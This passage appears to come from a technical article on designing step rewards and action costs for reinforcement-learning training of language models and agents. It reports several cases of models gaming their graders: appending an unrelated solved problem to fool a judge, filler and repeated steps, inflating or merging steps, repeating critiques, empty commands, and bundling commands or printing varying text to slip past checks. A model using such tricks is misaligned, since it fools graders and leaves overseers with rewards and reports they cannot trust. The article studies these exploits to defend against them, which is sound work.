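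Σ bₜ ≤ Σ cₜ, summed over the steps of the loop.

Removing a loop from a trajectory then never lowers the return. If the two sums are equal, padding doesn't change the return, and training may still strengthen it when a padded attempt happens to succeed. Training reliably discourages a loop only if the loop lowers the return.

Take a task with an outcome reward of 1 and a step reward of 0.1 for every action.

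| Attempt | Return without a cost | Return with a cost of 0.12 per step |
|---|---|---|
| Success in 5 steps | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Failure after 30 steps | 3.0 | −0.6 |
| Success after 30 steps | 4.0 | 0.4 |

Without a cost, the long failure earns twice as much as the short success. If these two attempts formed a group, group-relative training would subtract their average of 2.25, leaving −0.75 for the success and +0.75 for the failure. With the cost, the average is 0.15, and the success becomes positive and the failure negative. The cost also makes a short success earn more than a padded one.

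Making later rewards count for less doesn't solve the problem. With a discount factor of 0.99, an endless series of 0.1 rewards is worth 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10, or ten times the outcome reward.

In this example, every action earns the same step reward and has the same cost, so the designer could have dropped the step reward and set the cost at 0.02. A step reward is useful only if some actions earn it and others don't. If only helpful actions earned 0.1, each helpful action would lose 0.02 overall and each unhelpful one would lose 0.12, and the agent could still learn from the difference. The cost would then have to exceed the reward the grader gives to padding that it mistakes for helpful work.

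Whether a series of actions forms a loop depends on what the designer includes in the state. In the mountain-car problem, a standard test of reinforcement learning, a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. It passes the same point repeatedly but at different speeds, and because the state includes speed, this isn't a loop. The usual reward is a plain action cost, a deduction at every time step until the car reaches the top.

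A coding agent never returns to exactly the same state, because its session history keeps growing. For this check, a designer can treat two states as the same if the files are identical and the agent has learned nothing useful in between. Reading a file twice is then a loop. Creating fifty empty files is also padding, but it isn't a loop because the files have changed. In practice, the condition should therefore cover any series of actions that brings the task no closer to completion.

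### Step rewards that cancel around a loop

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a way to give step rewards without creating profitable loops. In their method, potential-based shaping, the designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, which estimates how close the task is to completion. A move from s to s′ earns

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. If γ = 1, an attempt that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T earns

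[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The potential of each state in between is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. In a loop, the last state is also the first, so the total is zero.

For a coding agent, the potential could be 0.1 times the number of passing tests. The agent gains 0.1 when it makes another test pass and loses 0.1 if it breaks that test again. If the designer gave 0.1 for each newly passing test but deducted nothing for breaking one, an agent could break and repair the same function ten times and earn as much as it would for finishing a task with an outcome reward of 1.

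The reverse is also true if the agent can get from any state to any other. When the rewards for moving between states add up to zero around every loop, all routes from one state to another earn the same total. The designer can then pick a starting state and use the total earned on the way to each other state as that state's potential.

Designers usually set the potential of every final state to zero. The shaping rewards then add up to −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. This also holds with a discount factor below 1, because the discounted total is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) and Φ(s_T) is zero. All policies gain or lose the same amount, so the best policy remains the best, although a poor choice of potential can slow down learning. An action cost, however, may change which policy is best because it favours shorter attempts.

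For the same reason, shaping has no effect in the simplest kind of group-relative training, which uses only the total reward of each attempt. All attempts at a task start from the same state, so shaping adds the same constant to each total, and subtracting the group's average removes it. Shaping can help only algorithms that use the rewards of individual steps. The designer also needs a way to measure progress in every state, which is much easier when the task is to fix a failing test suite than when it is an investigation that may produce nothing until its last hour.

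### Extra attempts at fooling the grader

Padding can pay even if there are no step rewards, because each extra attempt is another chance to fool an imperfect grader. Suppose the grader passes 2% of worthless submissions at random, and the agent can keep submitting until one passes. The chance of at least one pass in n independent submissions is

1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ,

which is about 64% for n = 50. If submissions are free, the agent has no reason to stop before it reaches the limit.

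With an outcome reward of 1, the next submission is worth 0.02 on average, however many have failed before it, so a cost above 0.02 per submission deters the agent from making even the first one. An agent that stops after its first pass, or after 50 failures, makes about 32 submissions on average. It can expect a net gain of about 0.64 − 0.32 = 0.32 if each submission costs 0.01, and a net loss of about 0.32 if each costs 0.03.

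The same cost also deters honest work on a hard problem if each honest attempt has only a 2% chance of success. To deter worthless submissions but not honest attempts, the cost must lie between their chances of passing. If honest attempts pass 10% of the time, a cost of 0.05 leaves them with an average gain of 0.05 and gives worthless submissions an average loss of 0.03. If honest attempts pass no more often than worthless ones, no cost can deter only the worthless ones, and the designer has to improve the grader. Reducing false passes from 2% to 0.2% would cut the chance that at least one of 50 worthless submissions passes from 64% to about 10%, without reducing the average gain from honest attempts.

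The effect of a cost also depends on which actions it applies to. Suppose an honest attempt takes 20 actions and a worthless submission takes one. At 0.005 per action, the honest attempt costs 0.1 and, with a 10% chance of success, only breaks even. The worthless submission still gains 0.015 on average. A cost per submission avoids this because it doesn't penalise the reading and testing that honest work requires.

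The 64% figure assumes the grader's errors are independent. A test suite usually gives the same verdict on the same code, so an agent gains nothing by resubmitting an identical wrong answer. The calculation better fits unreliable tests or a judging model whose verdict varies between readings. An agent that learns from each rejection may do better than 64%. Running the grader only once, after the attempt has ended, prevents repeated submission, but the agent may still be able to include several candidates in a single answer.

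Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, saw a similar exploit in the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Another language model judged its solutions without access to the right answers. Qwen learned to attempt the set problem and then append an unrelated one that it could solve. In one example, it answered 2.5 to a question about walking speeds, when the right answer was 204. It then multiplied a small matrix by −½, twice, and the judge gave it full marks. With two of the three kinds of judge, the training reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 steps. Accuracy on the test problems fell almost to zero.

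An action cost would have been a poor defence here. A few extra lines raised the reward from 0 to 1, so their cost would have had to nearly equal the outcome reward. Rahman and colleagues instead accepted only solutions with exactly one marked answer and nothing after it.

### Needless steps in mathematical reasoning

When a learned reward model scores individual steps, as a process reward model does, its errors can reward padding. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, using small language models that are now outdated. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. A correct answer earned a reward of 5. In some runs, a process reward model also gave each reasoning step a score of up to 1, and the policy earned the sum of these scores.

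In the runs with summed scores, the solutions grew longer and filled with steps that did not help solve the problem, until some steps were just a single word or an emoji. One solution received a return of 146.42, although a correct answer was worth only 5. The process reward model gave some of the filler low scores, such as 0.12 for the step "ready" and 0.13 for "nothing", but these scores were still positive, so 42 worthless steps at 0.12 each would add as much to the return as a correct answer.

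Filler scored above zero partly because of how the researchers labelled the training data. They had a language model complete each partial solution eight times, and they labelled the latest step correct if any of the eight completions reached the right answer. A step that adds nothing doesn't prevent later steps from reaching the right answer, so this method will often label it correct.

They tried two remedies. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold η from each step's score r and then caps the result at zero:

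min(r − η, 0).

With a threshold of 0.9, a step that scores 0.97 gets a reward of 0 and a step that scores 0.6 gets −0.3. No step can get a positive reward, so no loop can increase the total. Clip acts as an action cost that shrinks as a step's score rises and is zero above the threshold.

Delta, the other remedy, gives each step the difference between its own score and the next one's:

rₖ − rₖ₊₁.

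The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step earns only the outcome reward. Suppose four steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.7. They earn 0.1, −0.15, 0.95 and 0, which add up to 0.9, the score of the first step. If the policy inserts twenty filler steps after the first one, the total is still 0.9.

Delta resembles potential-based shaping because the intermediate scores cancel, but it can change which policy is best. PPO credits each step with the rewards from that point on. Under Delta, these add up to the step's own score plus the outcome reward, so the scores of later steps can't increase its credit. But an easy step that scores 0.97 still gets more credit than a difficult one that scores 0.7. Since a correct answer earns a reward of 5, the policy gains by choosing the easy step if that lowers its chance of success by less than 0.27 / 5, or about 5 percentage points.

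| Reward used in training | Accuracy on the MATH test set |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 24.90% |
| Correct answers only | 30.58% |
| Correct answers and summed step scores | 11.16% |
| Correct answers and Clip | 30.30% |
| Correct answers and Delta | 30.68% |
| Correct answers, Clip and Delta | 31.44% |

The 11.16% was measured at the end of the first pass through the training data, and performance fell further after that. Clip and Delta repaired the damage, but the step scores added little to training on correct answers alone. Across six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, using both Clip and Delta changed accuracy on this test by between −0.4 and +0.9 percentage points compared with training on correct answers only. The gains were somewhat larger, at 0.4 to 1.8 points, when the models sampled answers at random instead of always choosing the most likely next word.

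Gao, Xu and colleagues also tested a length penalty by padding a finished solution and comparing the returns. They added meaningless steps at the end, repeated a step from the middle, or repeated the last sentence. Even with the penalty, enough repetition gave the padded solution a higher return than the original. The total penalty was therefore smaller than the filler's total score, which violates the loop condition. If a process reward model scores a filler step at 0.97, a flat penalty has to exceed 0.97 per step to deter it.

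### Scoring a solution by its worst step

Besides bounding the total, another way to stop step scores from piling up is to use their minimum instead of their sum. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Stop Summation*, so a solution's score is that of its worst step. That step and every earlier one receive this score as credit, while later steps get zero. If three steps score 0.8, −0.4 and 0.6, their sum is 1.0 and their minimum is −0.4. Ten more steps that score 0.8 raise the sum to 9.0 and leave the minimum at −0.4.

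To use this rule in ordinary training code, they multiply each score rᵢ by the weight

exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σ exp(−rⱼ/T), summed over all steps j,

and then add up the results as usual. The lower a step's score, the larger its weight. At the setting they used in training, T = 0.1, nearly all the weight in this example falls on the step that scored −0.4.

A process reward model trained on human labels for individual steps gave wrong steps negative scores. Summing the scores still failed, although the resulting policy didn't repeat itself. In one attempt, three planning steps scored 0.97, 0.75 and 0.99, and four of the six solution steps that followed scored below zero. Under summation, a step's credit is its own score plus the scores of all later steps. The planning steps therefore received 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while the first solution step received −0.17 despite scoring 0.90, because later steps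 went wrong. Training on these credits taught the policy to describe how it would solve a problem without solving it.

Under the minimum rule, all nine steps of that attempt received negative credit, and the first wrong step received the most negative. Runs that summed the scores collapsed after 25 training steps, whereas runs with the minimum rule stayed stable for more than 200. On five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 39.5% before training, 48.3% after training on correct answers and 49.3% after training on worst-step scores alone. Adding known answers for a tenth of the problems raised the average to 53.3%. Almost all of that last gain came from one benchmark, AMC23. Without AMC23, the averages after training differ by less than a point. These results come from the best saved copy of each model, so they don't show how each run ended.

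With worst-step scores alone, the policy began to game the reward at around step 270, producing irrelevant phrases such as "Thank you." or nothing. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the process reward model, which reads from left to right and can't detect that no solution will follow a harmless opening. Scoring by the worst step may also contribute, since an answer with fewer steps has fewer chances to include a bad one. Checking replies against known answers prevented this because an empty reply never matches.

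The minimum rule doesn't penalise harmless padding. In a separate run that combined known answers with doubled step rewards, Qwen2.5-7B began to produce long, highly repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. The answer checker passed them, so training reinforced the repetition along with the solution. The first such attempts appeared at step 361, and training collapsed by step 365. Giving these attempts no reward when a program detected repetition helped little, because the policy learned to repeat itself in ways the program missed. A small penalty on length would have ranked the repetitive solutions below equally correct short ones, but the experiment didn't test one.

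### Step inflation and step reduction

Averaging step scores keeps the total within bounds, but it still rewards padding. In another experiment, Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a reward that combined the judge's final verdict with the share of steps it marked correct:

0.6 × verdict + 0.4 × (correct steps / all steps).

The verdict is 1 or 0, so the reward can't exceed 1. The policy learned to split simple operations into many small steps, a behaviour called step inflation. On one problem about number bases, its solution grew from 19 steps at training step 80 to 39 steps at training step 270. Both solutions reached the right answer, but the later one took nine steps to cover what the earlier one covered in two.

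If the judge marks one step wrong in each, the longer solution scores 0.6 + 0.4 × 38/39 = 0.990 and the shorter one 0.6 + 0.4 × 18/19 = 0.979. The difference is only 0.011, but this experiment used a form of group-relative training that divides by the spread of the group's scores. In a group of only these two solutions, the longer would count as +1 and the shorter as −1, the same as if one had passed and the other had failed. This combined reward gave the lowest accuracy of the four reward designs the researchers compared.

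Another design gave credit only to steps whose marks agreed with the outcome, ignoring correct steps in failed solutions and wrong steps in successful ones. Without a step penalty, the number of steps grew throughout training. The judge had difficulty assessing long solutions and marked few of their steps as wrong, so most of the padding kept its credit.

The opposite exploit, step reduction, appeared with a reward that divided each step's mark, +1 or −1, by the number of steps in the solution. The policy put its entire solution into one step. It gained from this because the training method also subtracted the average reward of all steps in the group, which could give two equally good solutions opposite credits. Suppose a group contains one solution with nine correct steps, which earn 1/9 each, and another with a single correct step, which earns 1. Both solutions total 1, but the average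 over the ten steps is 0.2. After the subtraction, the single step has a credit of 0.8, while the nine steps have about −0.089 each, or −0.8 in total.

Cheng and colleagues had the same problem when they subtracted an average for every step. Their policy also learned to write a single, extremely long step. They avoided this by spreading the average over a fixed maximum number of tokens, the short pieces of text a language model writes one at a time, so the division into steps no longer mattered.

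### Critiques that repeat themselves

Models that act as judges can also learn to pad. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to compare two answers, write critiques of them and choose the better one. A model could guess the better answer half the time, so a correct choice was weak evidence of a sound critique. The researchers therefore also rewarded the models for making the same points as a human critic.

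The training reward at first measured recall, the share of the human's points that appeared in the model's critique. Extra points can raise recall but never lower it, so the model wrote far too many. Its reward rose, but its benchmark results got worse.

The researchers then used the F1 score, which combines recall with precision. Precision is the share of the model's points that match the human's. Irrelevant points lower it, so the F1 score should discourage padding. After longer training, however, the model began to repeat the same critiques. Its reward for critiques rose while its choices between answers became less accurate.

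Repetition can raise F1 if the program that compares the critiques counts each copy as another match. Suppose a human makes four points, and the model makes two of them plus two irrelevant ones. Precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. If the model states each matching point four times, eight of its ten points match, so precision rises to 0.8 and F1 to about 0.62. In the researchers' main design, a critique earned its bonus only if F1 exceeded 0.5, so repetition alone could earn the bonus.

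Wang and colleagues responded by telling the language model that compared the critiques to check first for repeated arguments. They describe both episodes briefly and give no figures, so it is unclear how large the effect was or how well the fix worked. That design capped the bonus at 1 and required a correct choice, but neither limit prevented the exploit if it arose under the same rules.

### How the remedies compare

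The remedies affect the same padded solution differently. Suppose its four real steps score 0.9, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, and the policy inserts ten filler steps after the first one. The process reward model wrongly gives each filler step 0.95.

| Rule for step rewards | Total without filler | Total with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.2 | 12.7 |
| Sum, with a cost of 0.5 per step | 1.2 | 5.7 |
| Sum, with a cost of 1 per step | −0.8 | −1.3 |
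| Average | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Clip, with a threshold of 0.9 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Worst step | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Only the cost of 1 per step turns the filler into a loss. It also makes the honest steps a loss, so the outcome reward has to be large enough to offset them. The next section covers the risk that such costs teach an agent to do nothing. Under Clip, Delta and the worst-step rule, the filler leaves the total unchanged. If the process reward model instead recognised the filler and scored it 0.2, Clip would deduct 0.7 for each filler step and the worst-step total would fall to 0.2, while Delta's total would stay at 0.9. Averaging is the weakest way to bound the total, because any filler that scores above the current average raises that average.

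Potential-based shaping also gives no reward for filler that leaves the state's potential unchanged. It suits tasks where a program can measure progress, for example by counting passing tests. Clip, Delta and the worst-step rule are for tasks where only a learned model can judge the steps, and that model's errors still affect the reward. Cheng and colleagues needed some known answers to keep the worst-step rule stable, and Gao, Xu and colleagues used Clip and Delta alongside a reward for correct answers.

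If an agent is rewarded only for the outcome, any positive cost per action satisfies the loop condition, so the cost can be very small. This follows from the arithmetic, but none of these four groups tested it. They counted steps of written reasoning and critiques, not commands or edits by an agent with tools.

The collapse into a single step also shows that an agent may be able to choose what counts as one action. A coding agent penalized for each command could put ten commands into one script and incur only one penalty. Designers can reduce this incentive by basing the penalty on the number of tokens the agent writes or the computing time its actions use, since merging commands does little to reduce either.

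## Setting action costs without teaching the agent to do nothing

The cost per action has to be high enough that padding lowers the agent's return. If it is too high, honest work lowers the return too, and the agent maximises its return by stopping at once.

### When quitting earns more than trying

Suppose an honest attempt takes n actions at a cost of c each and succeeds with probability p, and success earns a reward of R. The expected return is pR − nc. Quitting before the first action returns 0, so trying is better only if

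p > nc / R.

If an attempt takes 20 actions, each with a penalty of 0.02, and success brings a reward of 1, the agent needs a better than 40% chance of success to gain from trying on average. An agent that succeeds three times in ten loses 0.1 per attempt on average, so training pushes it towards quitting, even though a penalty of 0.02 looks negligible next to the reward.

Quitting is sometimes useful. Suppose half the tasks are hopeless, the agent solves the others 90% of the time, and it can tell which kind it has after two actions. If it works through every task to the end, it earns 0.45 − 0.4 = 0.05 on average. If it drops the hopeless tasks after two actions, it earns 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.4) − 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.23. With a moderate action cost, the agent therefore earns more by recognising when to stop.

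p measures only the agent's current chance of success, which more training could raise. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time might reach 90%, but at these costs it loses 0.3 per attempt on average and may learn to quit before it improves. Once it quits every time, all the attempts in a group score the same, and group-relative training provides no learning signal. It is safer to start without a cost and add one when the success rate has settled, much as Knox and colleagues suggest raising the penalty for collisions as a car's driving improves.

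### The usable range

The cost needed to stop padding sets a lower limit. If a worthless one-action submission passes the grader with probability q, the cost must exceed qR to deter it, and it must stay below pR/n to keep honest work worthwhile. Both are possible only if p > nq. For 20-action tasks with a reward of 1 and a 2% rate of false passes, the limits are:

| Chance that honest work succeeds | Lower limit | Upper limit | Usable range |
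|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 to 0.04 |
| 40% | 0.02 | 0.02 | none |
| 20% | 0.02 | 0.01 | none |

A better grader reopens the range. With false passes at 0.2%, even the hardest of these tasks allows a cost between 0.002 and 0.01.

The conflict is milder when the padding comes from a step reward that every action earns, because honest actions earn it too. If that reward is b, the cost can be anywhere between b and b + pR/n. With a step reward of 0.1 and a 40% chance of success, any cost between 0.1 and 0.12 works, so the target is narrow but achievable.

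Tasks in a training set also differ in length. A 5-action task with an 80% chance of success is worth attempting at a cost of up to 0.16 per action, while a 100-action task with a 50% chance is worth attempting only up to 0.005. A flat cost of 0.02 would suit the short task but teach the agent to abandon the long one.

### Why small costs can have large effects

These limits assume that the size of the cost affects training. Versions of group-relative training that divide by the spread of the group's scores can remove that effect entirely.

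If a successful attempt earns 1 minus 0.01 per action, attempts of 5 and 10 actions earn 0.95 and 0.90. Each is 0.025 from the average of 0.925, and the spread is also 0.025, so dividing distance by spread gives the shorter attempt +1 and the longer −1. With a penalty of 0.001 per action, they earn 0.995 and 0.990 but still end up at +1 and −1. *When Should a VLM Look?* (2026), which studies models that decide when to call tools for examining images, proves that the size of the penalty per call cancels out in this way whenever every answer in a group is correct. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) shows, for another small reward, that the cancellation is only approximate in practice because training programs add a tiny constant to the spread to avoid dividing by zero.

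Adding two failed attempts, of 5 and 10 actions, to the group removes almost all of the cost's influence. At 0.001 per action, the spread is now about 0.5, nearly all of it from the difference between success and failure. The two successes count as 1.005 and 0.995, a gap of 0.01 instead of 2. The same cost therefore has 200 times as much influence when every attempt succeeds.

Groups in which every attempt fails are more dangerous. Without a cost, the agent learns nothing from such a group. With a cost of 0.0001 per action, a failure after 1 action earns −0.0001 and a failure after 39 actions earns −0.0039, which become +1 and −1 after normalisation. Training then favours giving up early, even though the inaction condition at this cost requires only a 0.2% chance of success on a 20-action task. An agent that solves a task 2% of the time fails every attempt in 85% of its groups of eight. *The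 Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) derives the same result for step rewards, whose size makes no difference in groups where every attempt fails.

One remedy is to skip the division. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that this improved both the quality and the variety of answers when a learned model set the reward, because the division had been magnifying noise. It made little difference when rewards were sparse and noise-free. *When Should a VLM Look?* keeps the division for the outcome but only subtracts the group's average from the costs, so an extra call always lowers an attempt's score by exactly the cost of that call. It also ignores costs in groups without a correct answer.

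*MemCalib* (2026) uses the name GDPO for a method that divides each kind of reward by its own spread. Doing the same with the outcome and the costs doesn't solve this problem, because costs then count as much as outcomes in every group where both vary, unless the designer gives costs a smaller weight when adding the two.

### Charging only successful attempts

A designer can also subtract the cost only when the attempt succeeds. The expected return becomes p(R − nc), which is positive for any p above zero if the total cost nc is below R. The agent with a 30% chance of success would then earn 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 on average instead of losing 0.1.

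Applying action costs only to successful runs removes the reason to quit hard tasks, but it is a weaker defence against repeated attempts to fool the grader. Failed submissions incur no cost until one passes, so the agent keeps trying until the accumulated cost would cancel the reward. With a reward of 1 and a cost of 0.02 per submission, that could take 50 attempts. The cost limits padding but does not deter the first worthless submission.

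Several designs penalize only calls above some limit. In *Synthesize and Reward* (2026), an agent earns reward for making the tool calls found in a reference solution, so extra calls raise its chance of a match. The penalty applies only above a limit that grows with the length of the reference solution, such as 6 calls for a 4-call solution. *Advancing SLM Tool-Use Capability using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) scales the reward down when the model makes more calls than expected. Scaling can shrink a positive reward but can't make it negative, so an agent that attempts the task never earns less than one that quits.

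Both need to know in advance how many calls a task requires. *LightSearcher* (2025) instead records the fewest searches the agent has used to answer a question correctly and reduces the reward only for searches beyond that number. But one lucky guess could set the number to zero, and later attempts that search to check the facts would then lose reward.

Costs can also differ by kind of action. If reading a file is free, running the tests costs 0.005 and submitting costs 0.05, an attempt with 14 reads, 5 test runs and 1 submission costs 0.075. With a reward of 1, the agent needs only a 7.5% chance of success to make trying worthwhile, compared with 40% at a flat cost of 0.02 per action. Free reading is safe under an outcome reward because reading earns nothing by itself.

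*One Tool Is Enough* (2025), which trains agents to navigate large code repositories, found that allowing more tool calls generally improved results. Its reward included the share of calls that worked, which could have taught the agent to call its tool as rarely as possible, but the number of calls held steady or rose in the experiments.

### Penalties for forbidden actions

*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) keeps the outcome reward and adds penalties for specific actions that a program can recognise as wrong. Li works at Pine AI, whose assistant makes phone calls for users, and the paper covers rules such as not calling outside business hours. An agent can break these rules and still complete its task, so an outcome reward alone doesn't discourage violations.

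A rule engine examines each action together with the state just before it. It attaches a penalty of λ to a forbidden action, such as overwriting a file the agent hasn't read, and a credit of β to an action that meets an obligation, such as reading the file first. The training program normalises these scores separately from the outcome reward and then combines them. Li and Shi give four rules for designing the penalties:

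1. Penalise an action that a program can detect, never a lack of progress. The easiest way to avoid unproductive steps is to take no steps.
2. Keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act.
3. Pair each penalty with a credit for doing the right thing instead.
4. Make sure the agent sometimes tries the right action during training, if necessary by showing it a few scripted examples, and don't let a judgement it can game decide what counts.

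They tested the second rule on mathematical proofs in Lean, a language whose software checks every step. When a penalty for rejected steps was the only reward, a model with 30 billion parameters stopped proving theorems in all three runs. Adding a credit led to perfect success in one run, but the other two still collapsed. No run collapsed with three other reward designs that had no penalty. A credit alone therefore doesn't make a badly chosen penalty safe.

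Li and Shi penalised destructive commands on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks for agents. Averaged over five runs, a model with 4 billion parameters committed 0.66 violations per attempt with the penalties, compared with 3.71 with the outcome reward alone. It hadn't simply become passive, because it also took about 13 productive actions per attempt instead of 4. It completed 9.7% of the tasks with the penalties and 12.2% without them, but this difference means little because the standard deviations between runs were 6 to 8 percentage points. With so few successes, the experiment also can't show whether the penalties would hold back a capable agent.

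In one test, a plain cost per step hurt training on a chain of four file-handling tasks. In simulated airline customer service, generic rules such as "confirm before calling" led the agent to stop making risky calls, and it lapsed into inaction within a few rounds of training. Rules taken from the airline's own procedures prevented this but did no better on average than the outcome reward alone. A program could check all of these rules, but the actions they permit also have to help with the task.

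In a software-repair test, a model with 8 billion parameters fixed essentially no bugs under either reward. With penalties and credits, it ran the tests 7.6 times per attempt towards the end of one run and 12.9 times towards the end of the other. Li and Shi acknowledge that this number rose partly because running tests earned credit. They see the rise as better engineering discipline, but the model could also have been running unnecessary tests. The drops in repeated errors and untested edits are better evidence of improvement, since the credits did not directly reward those changes.

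The paper is a preprint, and its experiments use models of at most 30 billion parameters on stand-ins for real phone calls. A coding agent planned and ran the experiments and wrote the paper under the two researchers' direction, so independent replication is especially valuable.

### Penalties for empty actions

Padding, or running commands that have no useful effect, is usually harmless, unlike forbidden actions. *Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) penalises it. Agents first plan a task as a series of stages, and a judging model and checks written in Lean and Python decide whether each stage met its goal. An agent can fool the judging model if, for example, a stage requires repeated attempts at a fix and the agent runs the same test several times to appear to have made them.

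The added signal, γ, is −1 for an empty step and 0 otherwise. A program flags six kinds:

- the third identical command in a row
- commands that do nothing, such as `true` or a timed wait
- shell commands that only print fixed text
- scripts that only print fixed text
- a step before the last one that contains no action
- a command the agent repeats within a stage without having changed anything

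Because γ is never positive, an agent can't earn anything by performing for this check.

The outcome α is 1 for success and −1 for failure, and the stage result β is 1 or −1. An ordinary step earns

r = α + wβ,

where w is 0.5 in a successful attempt and 0.2 in a failed one. A flagged step earns the lower of r and −1.

| Attempt and stage | Ordinary step | Flagged step |
|---|---|---|
| Success, stage goal met | 1.5 | −1 |
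| Success, stage goal missed | 0.5 | −1 |
| Failure, stage goal met | −0.8 | −1 |
| Failure, stage goal missed | −1.2 | −1.2 |

The penalty replaces the step's reward, so the loss varies. An empty command loses up to 2.5 in a successful attempt but nothing in a failed stage of a failed attempt. The other steps keep their own rewards, so one repeated command doesn't make the whole attempt a loss, and quitting still scores as a failure. The formula applies only when none of the group's attempts pass or at least 75% do. In all other groups, each step gets α, so an empty command in a successful attempt gets the same +1 as the repair.

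Wang and colleagues measured the effect of γ by repeating a 30-step training run of a 9-billion-parameter model without it. The model then solved 49.4% of SWE-bench Verified instead of 56.0% and made 18.7% more tool calls. It repeated commands 66.8% more often than before training, whereas the full method almost eliminated repeats. The comparison is useful because it includes both success and tool calls, and both improved with the penalty.

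It doesn't test the six rules separately, and it appears to rest on one run of each kind. It also doesn't show whether γ would help an agent trained on outcomes alone. Without γ, the agent was gaming the judge of the stages, so removing that judge would have been another remedy. The rules can also penalise honest work, since an agent may have good reason to wait for a server to start.

### Penalties for redundant steps

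A command can do something and still be unnecessary. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TrajEvolve*, look for such steps by replaying successful attempts. They remove one step, along with any later steps that depend on it, and run the rest again. If the task still succeeds, the removed steps were redundant. A successful attempt then earns

R − αρ,

where ρ is the share of redundant steps and α, here a penalty weight, is 1. Success earns 10 in their experiments, so even a very wasteful success scores far above a failure, and a long attempt without waste loses nothing.

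In one task in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator, the agent had to put a clean knife on a side table. It opened two drawers that held no knife, then found one on the countertop. The replay marked the four drawer steps as redundant, out of ten steps, so the attempt earned 9.6. But the agent couldn't have known that the drawers held no knife. Such penalties may teach it to search likely places first, which is useful, or to search too little in an unfamiliar house.

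The method produced short attempts and high success rates in both ALFWorld and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The success rates below are for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and success also rose with a 7-billion-parameter model. Wen and colleagues don't state the model size for the step counts.

| Training method | ALFWorld success | Steps per success | WebShop success | Steps per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
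| Ordinary group-relative training | 78.1% | 11.26 | 58.3% | 12.61 |
| GiGPO, which also compares individual steps | 86.7% | 8.76 | 67.2% | 5.33 |
| TrajEvolve | 92.2% | 7.91 | 71.9% | 5.15 |

GiGPO achieved most of the shortening without penalising redundancy, especially in WebShop. TrajEvolve also trains on attempts edited to remove redundant steps, and dropping this training reduced success more than dropping the credit for individual steps. The experiments don't isolate the effect of the redundancy penalty or compare it with a simple length penalty.

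The replay labels are hard to fake for actions that change the environment, because they depend on whether the task really succeeds. But replay can't determine whether an agent needed the information it gathered, so the method always labels actions that only gather information as necessary. An agent could therefore reduce its penalty by adding pointless ones. If the agent in the knife task added ten pointless looks around the room, the redundant share would fall from 4/10 to 4/20 and the deduction from 0.4 to 0.2. Each look would also earn the bonus for necessary steps. Wen and colleagues don't report such behaviour, and most actions in their two main environments do change something. They also tested ScienceWorld, where agents gather information much more often. Success rose there, but they give no step counts that would reveal this kind of padding.

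Failed attempts can't be checked by replay, so a learned model judges their steps. The agent earns a bonus for the steps before its first apparent mistake. On failures, the judging model agreed with GPT-5.2 about 85% of the time in ALFWorld and 77% in WebShop. Failed attempts earn no other reward, though invalid actions carry a penalty of 0.1, so an agent could in principle gain by writing a long, plausible beginning. The judging model's accuracy stayed stable over the first 50 rounds, and regularly retraining it on new successes may help, but nobody trained an agent specifically to fool it.

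Li and Shi's experiments give another reason to be cautious about learned judgements. Li and Shi replaced the rule engine with a copy of the agent's own model, which caught every violation, but about 6% of the cases it flagged were not violations. Agents trained on its penalties never completed the task. With the exact rules, success averaged 33% with a standard deviation of 47 points. One perfect run and two complete failures would produce those figures, so training with the rules was hardly reliable either.

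### Bundling several operations into one action

The effect of a cost per action depends on what the designer counts as an action. *Synthesize and Reward* counts tool calls instead of steps, so three calls made in parallel count as three. That works when each tool does one thing, but a single command-line call can run a whole script, so an agent can still lower its total cost by bundling several actions into one call.

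Bundling actions into a script is sometimes better than running them separately, as when one script renames 200 files. But the agent then has fewer chances to check intermediate results, so an early error can spread through everything that follows. Besides penalising the use of tokens or computing time, designers can have the sandbox count what the script does, such as the processes it starts, the files it changes and the network requests it sends.

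Agents can also evade rules against particular commands. Wang and colleagues analyse a script's structure, so an agent can't hide a fixed message by putting it inside a longer program that only prints. But it could print the current time, which isn't fixed, or change an irrelevant file between two runs of the same test. The wording of the rules allows these evasions, though the experiments don't report them. A designer who sees calls fall while computing time stays the same should suspect bundling rather than greater efficiency.

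### Blocking an action instead of penalising it

An action cost may not be the right way to prevent actions that an agent must never take. Leike and colleagues point out that blocking an action can work better than attaching a large penalty, because later rewards may outweigh the penalty. Suppose that deleting a customer's records incurs a penalty of 0.5 but raises the chance of earning a reward of 1 from 20% to 80%. The expected reward rises by 0.6, which is more than the penalty, so the agent still benefits from deleting the records. Raising the penalty to 5 would fix this case, but the agent would benefit again if a mistake in the reward let it collect more than 5 afterwards.

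A penalty also works only after the agent has tried the action, and in a live system the records are already gone by then. A block prevents even the first deletion, and it adds no penalty to the other actions the agent needs for honest work.

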